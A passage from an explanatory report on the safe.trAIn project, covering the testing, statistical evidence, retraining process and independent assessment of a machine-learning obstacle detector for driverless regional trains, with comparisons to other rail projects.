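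To improve accuracy, the researchers discarded descriptions for which CLIP's output was uncertain. They consider the loss of data acceptable, but it could bias the search. The people hardest to describe are probably small, blurred or partly hidden, and the detector is also most likely to miss these people.

Fraunhofer also had analysts look for weaknesses with an interactive tool called ScrutinAI. The tool lets them select a group, see how well the detector performs on it and go down to single images. The corresponding metric, visual inspection coverage, is unusual because it measures working time:

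coverage = hours of inspection / hours expected to be necessary

The value is 0.75 if analysts spend 30 of the 40 expected hours without finding an unacceptable weakness, and 0 if they find one. The reliability of a high value depends on the analysts, since someone who looked at the screen for 40 hours without concentrating would get a 1.

The metric was 0 for a development version of the project's person detector, and the detector's overall recall on the RailSem19 images was 17%. The analysts' individual findings are more informative than either figure. The detector found some people but missed others standing next to them in the same picture, and it mistook parts of the railway infrastructure for people.

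Weiß, Drabek and colleagues suggest that the railway might exclude inner-city areas from the ODD because the detector is weak there. This would severely restrict a regional train, since most regional lines begin or end in a town. They also recommend counting only people who are relevant to safety, which is reasonable as long as safety engineers define who is relevant before seeing which people the detector misses.

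### How much evidence is enough?

The count of twenty metrics means little, because several of them may measure nearly the same thing. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues counted metrics based on similar principles only once, but found it hard to determine how far the others overlap. They know of no established procedure for deciding when there are enough metrics for a property such as explainability.

The partners discussed two solutions. One is to check whether each claim in the safety argument has a metric that supports it, but this requires a complete argument of good quality. The other is to derive the necessary metrics from the standards, but current standards describe the properties too abstractly to specify how much coverage is enough.

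The thresholds for the individual metrics raise the same difficulty, and Röhrig did not yet find them convincing. TÜV NORD considers the approach suitable in principle but asks for fuller proof that the measures are as effective as the developers say. These objections are hard to dismiss because nobody has shown that a saliency overlap of 60% is safer than one of 50%, or which TCAV score a SIL 2 detector needs.

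The partners could investigate this by training ten versions of the track detector and comparing each version's saliency overlap with the number of obstacles the whole system misses. If versions with a higher overlap consistently missed fewer obstacles, the developers could justify a minimum overlap. If there was no relation, the overlap might still help them find faults, but the safety case should not include a threshold for it.

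## Testing in simulation and repeating the checks after each change

To find out whether higher saliency overlap goes with fewer missed obstacles, developers would have to run many versions of the whole system on the same scenes. This is hardly possible with real trains, so the safe.trAIn partners built a virtual test field, software that feeds recorded or computer-generated sensor data to the detection system and scores the output.

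### Test levels

The original plan had no written test strategy. Meller and colleagues report that the partners realised during the project that they needed one to define the tests' aims, methods and tools. The strategy has three levels: components, integration and system. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer sequence for a train that is to enter service. The table combines the two and adds an example for each level.

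| Level | What testers examine | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One trained model on labelled test images | The person detector overlooks people lying down |
| Integration | Several components together | The fusion assigns lidar points to the wrong person |
| Software system | The complete detection software | The system drops an obstacle that one detector found |
| Hardware in the loop | The software on the train's computers, with physical sensors | The computer takes too long over each image |
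| Field test in shadow mode | The system on a moving train, without control of the brakes | Wet rails cause false alarms |
| Field test in operative mode | The system while it controls the train | The train stops too late |

The virtual test field covers the first three levels, and the tests Meller and colleagues describe end there, which limits what can be learned from them. A recording can't react to the system under test. If the system requests braking 400 metres before a person, the recorded train continues at its original speed. The testers learn when the system detected the person, but they have to calculate whether the train would have stopped in time. They also don't learn whether the computer on the train would have been fast enough.

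### One run in the virtual test field

Suppose the testers want to know how the system handles a dummy standing on the track. A run has six steps:

1. Apache Airflow, a program that carries out tasks in a set order, starts the test.
2. It loads the sensor data for the scene from ai.store, Siemens Mobility's storage system for data and models, and converts them into the right format.
3. It loads the trained models from the same store and starts the version of the system that the testers have chosen.
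4. The system processes the scene, and the test field records the output, such as "person, own track, 290 metres".
5. The test field compares the output with the labels and calculates the metrics.
6. It returns the results to ai.store and also sends them to nLoop, a tool from Edge Case Research for managing the evidence in a safety case.

The Magdeburg team stored its results with the model and dataset versions used. This matters for a safety case because a recall of 98% is worthless as evidence if nobody knows which versions achieved it. The team also wrote a software library that reads the description of the operational design domain (ODD) and links it to the metrics, so testers can check, for instance, which weather conditions the test data cover. Connecting all this was laborious because the partners' programs used different data formats and interfaces.

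### From a sentence to a test scene

The partners took their method for building scenarios from the car industry. It has three levels of detail, which the following invented example illustrates.

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words, using terms from the ODD | A person stands on straight track in the rain |
| Logical scenario | A range for each quantity | Height 1.0 to 2.0 m, distance 50 to 600 m, rain 0 to 10 mm per hour |
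| Concrete scenario | One value from each range | Height 1.2 m, distance 320 m, rain 2 mm per hour |

A logical scenario contains any number of concrete ones, so testers have to choose which to run. If they pick values evenly from the range for rain, half of their rainy scenes will have more than 5 mm of rain per hour, which is far more heavy rain than a train normally runs in. Testing this way is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give the miss rate to expect in service.

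The Magdeburg team worked on scenarios with unusual objects on the line, other road users, different weather and incomplete sensor data. A test train might not encounter these situations in months of ordinary running.

### Real and synthetic test data

The real test data were Siemens Mobility's recordings of approaches to dummies at the HVLE site in Berlin, where the company already had a test vehicle with sensors for other projects. Dummies allow tests that would be too dangerous with a living person, but all the recordings show the same site and surroundings.

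BIT Technology Solutions generated the synthetic data, and Siemens Mobility advised on what the scenes should contain. Synthetic data is especially useful for events that rarely happen in reality. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail sector's digitalisation programme, gives the example of luggage lying on the track, a scene that can be simulated as often as needed without blocking a line. The programme expects to get much more of its training data from simulation than from recordings, because Germany's network has about 33,000 kilometres of line and every kind of weather.

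According to Röhrig, the test data arrived late, so the final safety case was ready only near the end of the project and the trial assessment also started late.

### What the partners published

Zeller listed the "quantitative evaluation of all approaches" in the virtual test field among the project's goals. The partners did write a validation report on the precision and recall of the whole system, but Meller and colleagues give neither figure. The published results are almost entirely verbal:

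- Meller and colleagues write that the partners successfully validated their technical concepts in realistic test scenarios and used the tests to improve the AI functions.
- Röhrig found the detection performance insufficient, and TÜV NORD the range.
- Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report that the partners could judge only qualitatively how much the metrics contribute to the safety case, because nobody had defined thresholds for them.

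These statements are compatible, since a test procedure can work well and reveal that the detector does not. But if the system missed 2% of obstacles, better training might be enough to reach the target, whereas if it missed 40%, the railway would probably need different sensors or a different design. Without the figures, nobody outside the project can tell which case applies.

### How many encounters the 1% target requires

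No test can prove that the detector misses at most 1% of dangerous obstacles, because a poor detector may pass by chance. Engineers therefore often ask for 95% confidence, which means that a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

If a detector misses exactly 1% of obstacles, its chance of finding every one in n independent encounters is 0.99ⁿ. The test needs the smallest n for which this chance is no more than 5%:

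0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So 299 encounters without a miss are enough. If the test allows one miss, the chance of passing includes the cases with exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This requires 473 encounters. The last two columns of the table show how likely a detector that meets the target is to pass.

| Misses allowed | Encounters required | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
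|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A detector twice as good as the target would therefore fail the shortest test more than three times out of four. To pass reliably, developers need a much better detector or a much longer test.

Testers also have to fix the number of encounters in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 encounters, gets one miss and then continues to 473, hoping for no more misses. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

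None of these numbers is large. If one approach to a dummy takes 15 minutes, a test vehicle could complete 299 in about 75 hours. Schnitzer and colleagues, however, consider the number of samples needed for a statistically significant estimate impractically high. Both views can be right, because the number grows when the test has to cover separate situations. To show 99% detection separately for people and for heavy obstacles, by day and by night, and in clear air, rain and fog, the railway would have to test 12 combinations. At 299 encounters each, that is 3,588 encounters, or almost 900 hours of driving. With 100 combinations, it is 29,900 encounters.

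Waiting for real obstacles would take too long. If each train meets one dangerous obstacle a year, a fleet of 50 would take about six years to encounter 299.

### Why 300 images are not 300 encounters

The test vehicle takes ten images a second, so it collects 300 in a 30-second approach. A detector tends to repeat its mistakes from one image to the next, so these 300 images contain little more information than a few well-chosen ones.

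Statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent observations such a collection is worth:

effective number = images / (1 + (images per approach − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike the results within one approach are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten approaches of 300 images each and a correlation of 0.9, the effective number is 3,000 / 270.1, or about 11, which is far short of 299 even if all 3,000 results are correct.

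Counting approaches instead of images is not enough to make the test encounters independent. If the test vehicle approaches the same dummy on the same track 299 times, the test shows only that the detector finds that dummy on that track. The same applies to simulation, where a computer can produce thousands of scenes from a handful of digital people. To count as independent, the encounters have to differ in the ways that real ones do, including the person's size, clothing and posture, the background and the light.

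### Do the tests resemble real operation?

The calculation also assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of those the train will meet in service. Staged tests are never a random sample, because someone chooses the scenes. Röhrig, the assessor, was not yet convinced that the tests were representative or statistically significant, but did not specify how many tests would have been enough. The Magdeburg team shared the aim of statistically meaningful results and had designed its scenarios to produce them.

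A rough calculation shows how much depends on representativeness. Suppose certain kinds of encounter don't appear in the test at all. In the worst case, the detector misses every one of them:

highest possible miss rate = share covered × miss rate in the test + share not covered

If the test covers 95% of real encounters and demonstrates a miss rate of 1% for these, the overall rate could still be 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, because the detector might miss every obstacle in the situations not covered. To demonstrate an overall rate of 1%, those situations could make up no more than 1% of real encounters, even if the detector never failed in the covered ones. This would be very hard to show for a test with dummies on one freight site in Berlin, since snow, tunnels and people on bicycles could each account for more than 1% of the encounters on some line.

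The worst case is unlikely, since a detector that finds walkers will also find many cyclists. But the developers have to argue this, however many tests the detector passes. A sensible first step would be to collect drivers' reports of real encounters on the intended line and compare them with the list of scenarios.

### The gap between synthetic and real images

Synthetic scenes could fill many of these holes, but the detector may not treat them like real ones. Computer-generated images can have sharper edges, less noise and more regular surfaces than camera images, a difference specialists call the reality gap. A network trained on synthetic images may learn to rely on such details and fail on the real track. Tests that also use synthetic images may not reveal the problem.

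Comparing the images pixel by pixel doesn't help, because two photographs of the same place also differ in nearly every pixel. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore compare how the network deals with the two kinds of image. Their argument for the track detector has two requirements:

|performance on real images − performance on synthetic images| ≤ ε₁

difference in internal activations between real and synthetic images ≤ ε₂

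For the first, they measure performance by intersection over union (IoU). They consider IoU alone insufficient because scores depend heavily on the datasets. A network could score 90% on both real and synthetic images, but fail to detect distant track in the real images and track in heavy rain in the synthetic ones.

The second requirement concerns the inside of the network, where each artificial neuron produces a number, its activation, for every image. If a neuron usually produces about 0.2 for real images and 0.8 for synthetic ones, the network is responding to something that distinguishes them. The developers record the activations in selected layers for many images of both kinds and measure how far apart the two distributions are. If the distance exceeds ε₂, they must treat the synthetic data as questionable.

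For a fair comparison, the synthetic and real images have to show similar scenes. If most of the synthetic scenes are rainy and most of the real ones are sunny, the activations may differ because of the weather. The developers could avoid this by recreating the HVLE recordings in simulation, with the same track, dummies and lighting.

This argument is reasonable, but Schnitzer and colleagues give no values for ε₁ and ε₂, and synthetic data was one of the four AI safety concerns that the project left open. The real data arrived late and was limited, which probably contributed to this.

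The main difficulty, which more data would not have removed, is that developers can measure the gap between real and synthetic images only where they have real ones, but they want synthetic images mainly for situations where they have none. A network that responds the same way to real and synthetic dummies may still respond differently to a real landslide and a synthetic one.

The target is also very strict for such a comparison. Suppose the system finds 99.5% of obstacles in simulation. To conclude that it finds at least 99% in reality, the developers must know the gap to within half a percentage point. If the real recall is about 99%, estimating it that precisely with 95% confidence takes roughly:

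1.96² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520 real encounters

With that many real encounters, developers could test the system directly, without the synthetic ones. Comparing IoU requires fewer images, because each image yields a graded score instead of a hit or a miss, but a small gap in IoU doesn't guarantee a small gap in missed obstacles. Synthetic tests are therefore most convincing for finding faults, which developers can then check with real recordings.

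### Safe MLOps

All these tests apply to one version of the detector. Railways usually update safety-related software only every few months or years, because reassessing it takes so long. Zeller and colleagues expect learned components to change more often, because the train may meet situations in which the model behaves oddly, the surroundings may change, and new laws may require new tests.

Software companies handle frequent changes by automating the steps from a code change to a tested release. Applied to machine learning, this is called machine learning operations (MLOps). Zeller and colleagues found that existing versions covered neither the system around the model nor its safety, so they designed "safe MLOps" with three connected strands.

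| Strand | Stages |
|---|---|
| System engineering | Domain analysis with the ODD; system specification; detailed architecture; conventional software; integration of software and models; virtual test field; integration with hardware; field test; operation |
| Data and model | Data preparation; model design; training; model verification |
| Safety | Hazard and risk analysis; analysis of failures and deficiencies; safety concept; safety case; independent assessment; monitoring and data collection in operation |

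The first and third strands follow EN 50126. The process leaves out only two of the standard's 12 phases, manufacture and decommissioning, which are the same whether or not a train uses machine learning. The added strand, for data and models, receives the ODD, the architecture and the safety requirements from the other two and returns a trained model and evidence about it.

Suppose a train in service repeatedly flags people on electric scooters as unfamiliar. The operator collects the recordings, and the developers label them and retrain the detector. They verify the new model on its own, combine it with the rest of the software and run the virtual test field. The results go into the safety case. An independent assessor examines the case after the hardware and field tests, and the new version goes into operation only after this assessment.

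### What the pipeline updates and what people must check

safe.trAIn built part of this process as an automatic pipeline with GitLab Runner, which starts programs whenever somebody changes the code, together with ai.store and nLoop. Meller and colleagues report that a change to the model or a parameter automatically updates the affected part of the safety case, and that the partners showed how the related safety analyses and test results stay consistent. With nLoop, the developers could set thresholds for the metrics and generate validation reports. They did this as an example for two components, the track detector and mid-level fusion.

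Zeller and colleagues are more cautious about automation. They think a safety analysis without experts is hardly possible, and they note that some stages, such as defining the architecture, can't be automated. A division of labour after retraining could look like this:

| The pipeline can repeat | People still have to |
|---|---|
| Component and system tests on stored data | Decide whether the scenarios are still the right ones |
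| Calculation of metrics and comparison with thresholds | Set and justify the thresholds |
| Saliency maps and data-quality plots | Interpret them |
| Validation reports and their links to the safety case | Judge whether the argument still holds |
| A list of obstacles that only the new version misses | Decide whether these misses are acceptable |

The last row is especially important for neural networks. Suppose the old version missed 5 of 1,000 obstacles, all of them boxes, and the new version also misses 5, all of them children. The recall is the same, so the pipeline would report a pass, but no railway should release the new version.

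Users can also upload a model to bridgefield's SafAIre platform and have it evaluated with standard data and metrics. Engel and Ortmeier see a possible business in offering this as a service. The platform's digital signatures protect a report from later changes, which helps an assessor who receives many versions. The signatures can't show that the tests were suitable.

Automation also makes it easier to test many versions until one passes by chance. If developers test ten versions that each miss 1% of obstacles, using 299 new encounters every time, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. If they reuse the same encounters instead, they learn which scenes cause trouble and adapt the detector to them, so after many rounds a perfect score shows mainly that the detector can handle those scenes. The team should therefore keep some encounters out of development until the final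 test of a release, and replace them once it has used them to improve the detector.

### Would a retrained detector need a new approval?

The process includes an independent assessment before each release into operation, so a retrained detector would need one. It is unclear how extensive this assessment should be. Zeller and colleagues list two unanswered questions: how developers can supply the necessary documents at the end of every short development cycle, and how an assessor can reuse earlier results after the system changes.

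CSM-RA also supports repeating the checks, since it applies to every significant change to the railway. Adding a few thousand training images would be hard to defend as a minor change, because retraining can make the network lose old abilities, and nobody can tell from the new images which ones.

The assessor could probably reuse evidence that doesn't depend on the weights, such as the hazard analysis, the labelling guidelines and the structure of the argument, if the operating conditions stay the same. The test results for the old model are not valid for the new one. Repeating the tests on stored recordings takes only computing time, but collecting the 3,588 fresh encounters in the earlier example would take almost 900 hours of driving for each release, which would make monthly updates unrealistic.

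Shadow mode, in which a new version runs on trains in normal service while the approved version keeps control, could reduce the effort. The developers would examine every case in which the two versions disagreed. Trains in normal service meet few dangerous obstacles, so this would reveal new false alarms much sooner than newly missed obstacles. An operator would probably do best to release improvements together once a year and to respond to urgent weaknesses by restricting operation, for example with a lower speed at night, until the next version has passed its assessment.

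## What the independent assessors concluded

safe.trAIn rehearsed the independent assessment of its safety case with TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD. The first two have published their conclusions. Both found the project's method promising, but the detector did not yet perform well enough and the proof of its safety was still incomplete.

### How the trial assessment worked

According to Röhrig, TÜV Rheinland planned to start by setting requirements and criteria for acceptable risk. During development, it would check whether the partners met them and whether their methods of proof were suitable. At the end, it would examine the finished safety case, including the methods and tools used to produce it.

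The first part went largely to plan, but the final examination started late because test data were missing, which probably left the developers little time to respond. In an ordinary approval, an assessor might object to a threshold, and the developers would justify or change it and resubmit the document. A second round could have settled some of the objections in safe.trAIn.

Meller and colleagues report that the three companies based their joint concept assessment on the concepts for the safety argument, the test results and other findings from the project. The safety case drew on the partners' validation reports. Because the detector was only a prototype, the assessors considered both how the developers had shown that its learned functions were suitable and how they planned to show this in future, so part of the assessors' opinion concerns a plan.

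The assessors also reviewed only a partial safety case. TÜV NORD describes it as essentially limited to the problems of AI, and Röhrig adds that the procedure covered only the parts that assessors could check. This was a sensible use of limited time, since railways already know how to assess power supplies, wiring and ordinary software.

However, some problems arise from how the AI interacts with the rest of the system. For example, a neural network puts a heavy load on a processor, and many processors slow down when they get hot. On a summer afternoon, the system might need half a second for each image instead of a tenth. Assessors who examine only the AI could easily overlook this.

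### Assessors who belonged to the consortium

All three TÜV companies were partners in the project they assessed. TÜV Rheinland also helped to develop the basis of the safety argument it assessed. It led the work package on requirements, took part in the steering committee and contributed to the architecture and the safety concept. Röhrig of TÜV Rheinland writes "we" when he explains why the argument used CSM-RA and an event tree.

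In a real approval, it would be a conflict of interest for the assessors to work with the developers. TÜV Rheinland's brochure *Global Rail* lists independent assessment under CSM-RA among the company's services, and an independent assessment body is supposed to be separate from the developers. The arrangement makes more sense for a research project, because nobody had rules for assessing such a detector and the developers needed to find out early what an assessor would accept.

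The assessors were not independent of the project, which gave them a reason to be lenient, so their harsh findings about the detector are quite credible. Their praise for the method deserves more caution, because they were partly praising their own work. The consortium included no approval authority, so it is still unclear whether one would accept the method.

### Where the two TÜV reports agree and differ

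| Subject | Röhrig, for TÜV Rheinland | TÜV NORD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Detection performance not yet sufficient for the intended use | Functional requirements not yet met, especially the range of 600 metres |
| Safety case | Not yet convincing in many respects | Less mature than for conventional software |
| Method | Promising, but needs more comprehensive and precise execution | Suitable in principle, but needs more complete and thorough execution in many places |
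| Proof that the safety measures work | Extremely laborious, and incomplete | The main point that needs more work |
| Development tools | Not examined | Not examined |

TÜV NORD and Röhrig differ mainly on what was wrong with the detector. TÜV NORD emphasises its short range, which a railway can respond to by running trains more slowly. With a range of 300 metres and a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², a train could still stop from just under 80 km/h, or from a somewhat lower speed if reaction time is included. Röhrig criticises detection performance in general. If the detector also overlooks people at close range, running more slowly won't solve the problem.

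Röhrig's wording also varies. His report describes the performance as "not yet" sufficient, while the accompanying summary sheet says that the performance rules out the intended use. His report is slightly more optimistic about the method than TÜV NORD's, saying that the partners would "merely" have to carry it out more fully and precisely. This seems too generous, because the missing parts include convincing thresholds, representative tests and proof that the measures work, all of which an assessor needs.

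The last item explains much of the criticism. It is easy to document that annotators checked every label twice, but much harder to show how many missed obstacles the second check prevented. Röhrig makes similar objections to the redundancy and the heatmaps, and also finds it difficult to explain how the individual learned components work.

He suggests that limited resources and data may be partly to blame. Meller and colleagues report that Siemens Mobility had growing staff turnover and applied in 2022 and 2024 to redirect funds to bring in outside specialists. A better-staffed project would probably have got further with the tests, but perhaps not much further with the thresholds, because nobody yet knows how to derive most of them.

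The method is also hard to judge from a single inadequate detector. A good method has to reject unsafe detectors and accept safe ones. safe.trAIn could only test whether the method rejects an unsafe detector, and this was an easy case because a few test runs at 600 metres would have been enough to reject it. A more demanding trial would use two detectors, one that misses 0.8% of obstacles and one that misses 1.5%, without telling the assessors which is which.

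### The developers' own assessment

In their closing remarks, Meller and colleagues see significant progress towards a structured procedure for the safety case. The results they cite include the list of AI safety concerns with countermeasures, the concept for the safety argument, a clearly defined architecture, the safe MLOps process and the two DIN specifications. Nearly all of these are procedures or documents, while the assessors mainly criticised the detector and the evidence, so there is little conflict between the two views.

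They also admit that a full safety case takes considerable effort because machine learning is complex and uncertain. They advise later projects to automate producing and checking evidence, to show at several levels of the system why it makes its decisions, and to apply strict systems engineering.

The developers describe the trial assessment more favourably than the assessors do. They write that the assessors found the approach plausible and understandable, and mention one reservation, the prototype stage. They also list among the central results how to prove that the safety measures work, the area where both TÜV companies found the largest gaps. The two accounts are compatible if the developers worked out what such proof should look like but did not complete it.

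Meller and colleagues conclude that the assessment provides a framework for a future assessor's report under EN 50129 and lays the basis for approving a driverless regional train. The first claim is reasonable, but the second goes too far as long as the detector doesn't work well enough, because even a perfect framework would then lead to a rejection.

### Tools that shape the detector

EN 50128 and EN 50716 sort development tools into three classes by what a faulty tool could do to the finished software. The last column applies the classes to an obstacle detector.

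| Class | What a fault in the tool could do | Conventional example | Example for a learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing directly, because the tool's output doesn't become part of the program or its data | Text editor for requirements | Text editor for labelling guidelines |
| T2 | Hide a fault that is already there | Test software | Program that calculates recall |
| T3 | Put a fault into the product | Compiler, which translates program code for the computer | Training software that calculates the weights |

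Class T3 includes tools that produce data for the product, and a network's weights are data. Röhrig writes that machine learning uses many tools whose results the user can't fully check, and that these often belong to T3. Labelling software is T3 when its labels are used for training and T2 when they are used only for testing. Even the program that calculates recall can become T3, because developers often save a network after each round of training and keep the version with the best score. A wrong score would then put the wrong weights on the train.

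Faults in a compiler are comparatively easy to find because the programmer has written down what the program should do. If the code calls for braking when an obstacle is closer than 400 metres, and the compiled program brakes only at 300, a test will reveal the difference. Developers can also compare the results with those from a second compiler.

Nobody knows in advance which weights the training should produce. TÜV NORD points out that this makes tool faults that affect the product harder to discover.

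A fault in the software that loads the images could shift some labels sideways by a few pixels. Training would still finish without an error message, and the network might find 97.7% of people instead of 98.0%. Training it again with different random starting weights might change the result by just as much, so the developers would have no reason to suspect a fault. But the extra 0.3 percentage points of misses are almost a third of the 1% that the target allows.

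If the final tests are good enough, they will catch most bad detectors that result from faults in training tools. This reliance on testing makes the test tools more important than they are for conventional software, where reviewers can also read the code. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) explains that automatic test tools need qualifying because an undetected failure in one could mask errors in the system it tests. For example, if a program records every scene it fails to load as passed, 20 missed people could disappear from the results.

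SafAIre, the evaluation platform that Engel and Ortmeier describe, would be one candidate for such a check. Röhrig writes in his summary sheet that some of the tools for testing and evaluating the AI were insufficiently qualified, but in his report he writes that the project did not examine qualification at all. Either way, an assessor had no proof that the tools calculated correctly.

### What tool qualification would have to show

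For a T3 tool, the railway software standards require evidence that its output matches a specification or that somebody will detect failures in it. No one can write a specification for millions of weights. The developers could instead divide the process into steps and check each one:

| Step | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The software saves each box ten pixels too far to the left | Label artificial images in which the positions are known |
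| Loading images | The software mirrors an image but not its label | Draw the labels onto the loaded images and look at them |
| Training | The software calculates the wrong slopes for the weights | Change a weight slightly and measure the error again |
| Conversion for the train's computer | The software rounds the weights too much | Run both versions on the same images and compare the results |
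| Evaluation | The software counts misses as hits | Enter results with a known number of misses |

The check on training recalculates the slope that determines how far each weight moves. If raising one weight by 0.001 raises the error from 0.2400 to 0.2403, the slope is 0.0003 / 0.001 = 0.3, and the training software should report almost the same value. Developers can repeat this for a sample of weights in a small network, but it won't reveal faults that occur only in large networks or after days of training.

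*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) describes an alternative from the car industry, which is to train with two frameworks that differ internally, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and then test the finished models extensively. It concludes that both frameworks then need only the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1. For a tool that manages the machine-learning life cycle, it cites an orderly development process, use on thousands of computers, many small tests and an independently developed set of validation tests.

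This argument would not apply to railways unchanged. The railway class depends on what the tool can do, while the car standard's confidence level also depends on how likely the developers are to notice a fault. A training framework would remain T3 even if the developers used a second one, but the second could help them detect failures in the first. It wouldn't help them detect faulty labels, because both networks would learn from the same labels. The two networks would also disagree on some images even if neither framework had a fault, so the developers would have to decide how much disagreement is suspicious.

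A supplier can help by providing a qualification kit. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), such a kit may contain a description of the tool's functions, user instructions, a list of error messages, requirements and test reports. The tool's user is still fully responsible, and the qualification covers only a specific application. A train manufacturer therefore couldn't rely on a certificate that a carmaker had obtained for the same framework.

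Frequent retraining would make tool qualification more expensive. The developers would have to either justify a new version of the framework each time they retrain, or keep the old version for years and show that none of its known faults affects the detector. Röhrig wants tool qualification to become a fixed part of future safety arguments.

### From checking rules to judging one case

With conventional software, an assessor mainly checks whether the developers followed the rules, so two assessors who read the same files should usually reach the same conclusion.

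The rules leave some questions about a learned detector unanswered, such as whether 2% of wrong labels is tolerable or whether the test scenes include enough children. Röhrig expects the assessment to focus on the particular application and to depend heavily on the assessors' expertise. One assessor may accept 2% because the network performed well in tests, while another may insist on 0.5% because most of the wrong labels concern distant people. A manufacturer could then seek out the more lenient assessor.

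The similar conclusions of TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD are not much evidence of consistency, because the companies worked on the same project and wrote a joint assessment. A better trial would give one safety case to two teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose team A raises 20 valid objections and team B raises 15, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25. If the teams work independently and all objections are equally easy to find, the total number is about:

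20 × 15 / 10 = 30

About five problems would then have been missed by both teams. The true number would probably be higher, since some problems are hard for everyone to spot.

Shared catalogues of questions could make assessments more consistent. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives developers a systematic guide to making AI trustworthy and assessors a structured way to examine it. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* presents an audit method that translates the duties in the EU's AI Act into testable criteria. With a catalogue, both teams would at least ask about the labels. They could still disagree about the 2% unless the catalogue set a limit, and a limit that suits a factory sorting machine may be far too loose for a train.

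The change also makes assessment more expensive. An assessor needs people who understand both railways and machine learning, and who must work through each new argument from the beginning. The automation that Meller and colleagues recommend mostly makes evidence cheaper to produce, and could even increase the assessor's work if every retrained model comes with several hundred pages of new results.

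### How far the results transfer to other applications

The partners disagree about how easily others can use the results. DIN writes in its project summary that the two specifications ensure the results can be transferred to other applications. Röhrig thinks the results cannot simply be transferred or generalised at present, because the project tailored its procedure closely to one application and examined only parts of the safety case. His view is more convincing, because the specifications contain no evidence or thresholds that another developer could reuse.

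How much a developer can reuse depends on what changes. If the same detector is to run on a second line with tunnels and heavy snow, the developer can keep the labelling process, the list of AI safety concerns and the structure of the argument, but has to revise the operating conditions and show again that the data and tests match them.

A different function would require more changes. To use the approach for a camera that reads signals, a manufacturer would need a new risk analysis and a much stricter target, and would probably have to use a rate per hour instead of a probability of failure on demand. The 1% target for obstacles rests on the assumption that a train meets a dangerous one less than once a year. A regional train may pass 100 signals a day, so a 1% miss rate would mean one unread signal every day.

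Siemens Mobility has already used parts of the work, such as the description of operating conditions, in a follow-up project called AutomatedTrain. Global Railway Review reports that AutomatedTrain combined practical tests on a train with groundwork for future approval processes, so approval was still to come.

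## How other rail projects argue the safety of obstacle detection

safe.trAIn added material on machine learning to an EN 50129 safety case and took the human driver as its yardstick. Other rail projects depart from this approach at various steps. Some apply a different standard to the learned parts, while others depend much more on redundancy or on simple checks of the detector's answers.

### Two sets of standards for one train

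*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, proposes certifying as much of the train as possible under the railway standards EN 50128 and EN 50129, and using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, for the rest. Unlike the railway standards, UL 4600 has detailed requirements for machine learning.

The proposal depends on a strict division of the on-board software. A central part, the kernel, supervises the train's speed and controls the brakes. Engineers can specify all its behaviour in advance, including when to hand over to a remote operator, so it needs no machine learning. Separate modules interpret the sensor data. If the obstacle detection module reports something 350 metres ahead, the kernel decides whether ordinary braking is enough.

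Many of the UL 4600 requirements for learned perception resemble safe.trAIn's list of AI safety concerns. For example, the training data must represent the operating conditions, and errors must not be concentrated in one group, such as people in wheelchairs. The requirement for explanations is stricter because a correct answer passes only if the network reached it for the right reason, so a network that recognises a child by the doll in the child's hand would fail.

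Using UL 4600 avoids the railway software standard's "not recommended" rating for machine learning. But UL 4600 has no numerical requirements for each SIL, so developers would still have to justify their thresholds, which was a weak point of safe.trAIn's safety case. A European assessor would also have to accept an American standard whose examples and checklists mostly concern cars.

According to Thomas and Conrad, the method of the French research institute Railenium instead assigns safety activities to three levels: the whole train, systems that contain learned components, and the learned software itself. This is closer to safe.trAIn, which had separate safety cases for individual learned components.

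### Why the limit is 120 km/h

Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that assessors could certify freight trains, metros and trams with this design, but not high-speed passenger trains, because the published experiments they found at the time supported reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. Better sensors could raise this limit. High-speed trains would need far better ones, because a train braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 690 metres to stop from 120 km/h but 3,000 metres from 250 km/h.

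Regional trains, the subject of safe.trAIn, belong to neither group. A train running at 100 km/h on a branch line would be within the limit, but one running at 160 km/h would exceed it.

Haxthausen and colleagues also consider a system that relies only on trained perception "currently not certifiable". Railways have far fewer images than carmakers, so estimates of a network's error rate are less trustworthy. The team therefore pairs every learned channel with a conventional one. safe.trAIn's architecture included a conventional lidar detector for the same purpose, but the prototype apparently lacked one.

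Their evaluation was a thought experiment and did not calculate the remaining risk. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska made such a calculation in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*.

### A risk model for freight trains

The model concerns slow freight trains without staff on board. It allows 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the limit for SIL 3, whereas safe.trAIn chose SIL 2 and a probability of failure on demand. Both cite the ATO-Risk study. Gleirscher and colleagues read it as requiring at most SIL 3 for obstacle detection and allowing a lower level under certain conditions.

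The two projects also differ greatly on how often a train needs the detector. safe.trAIn assumed less than one dangerous obstacle a year. The freight-train model assumes two events a day, or 730 a year, though these include degraded sensor data as well as obstacles.

The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, each with its own camera. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and uses the shorter distance if their estimates differ. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so any of the six channels can stop it.

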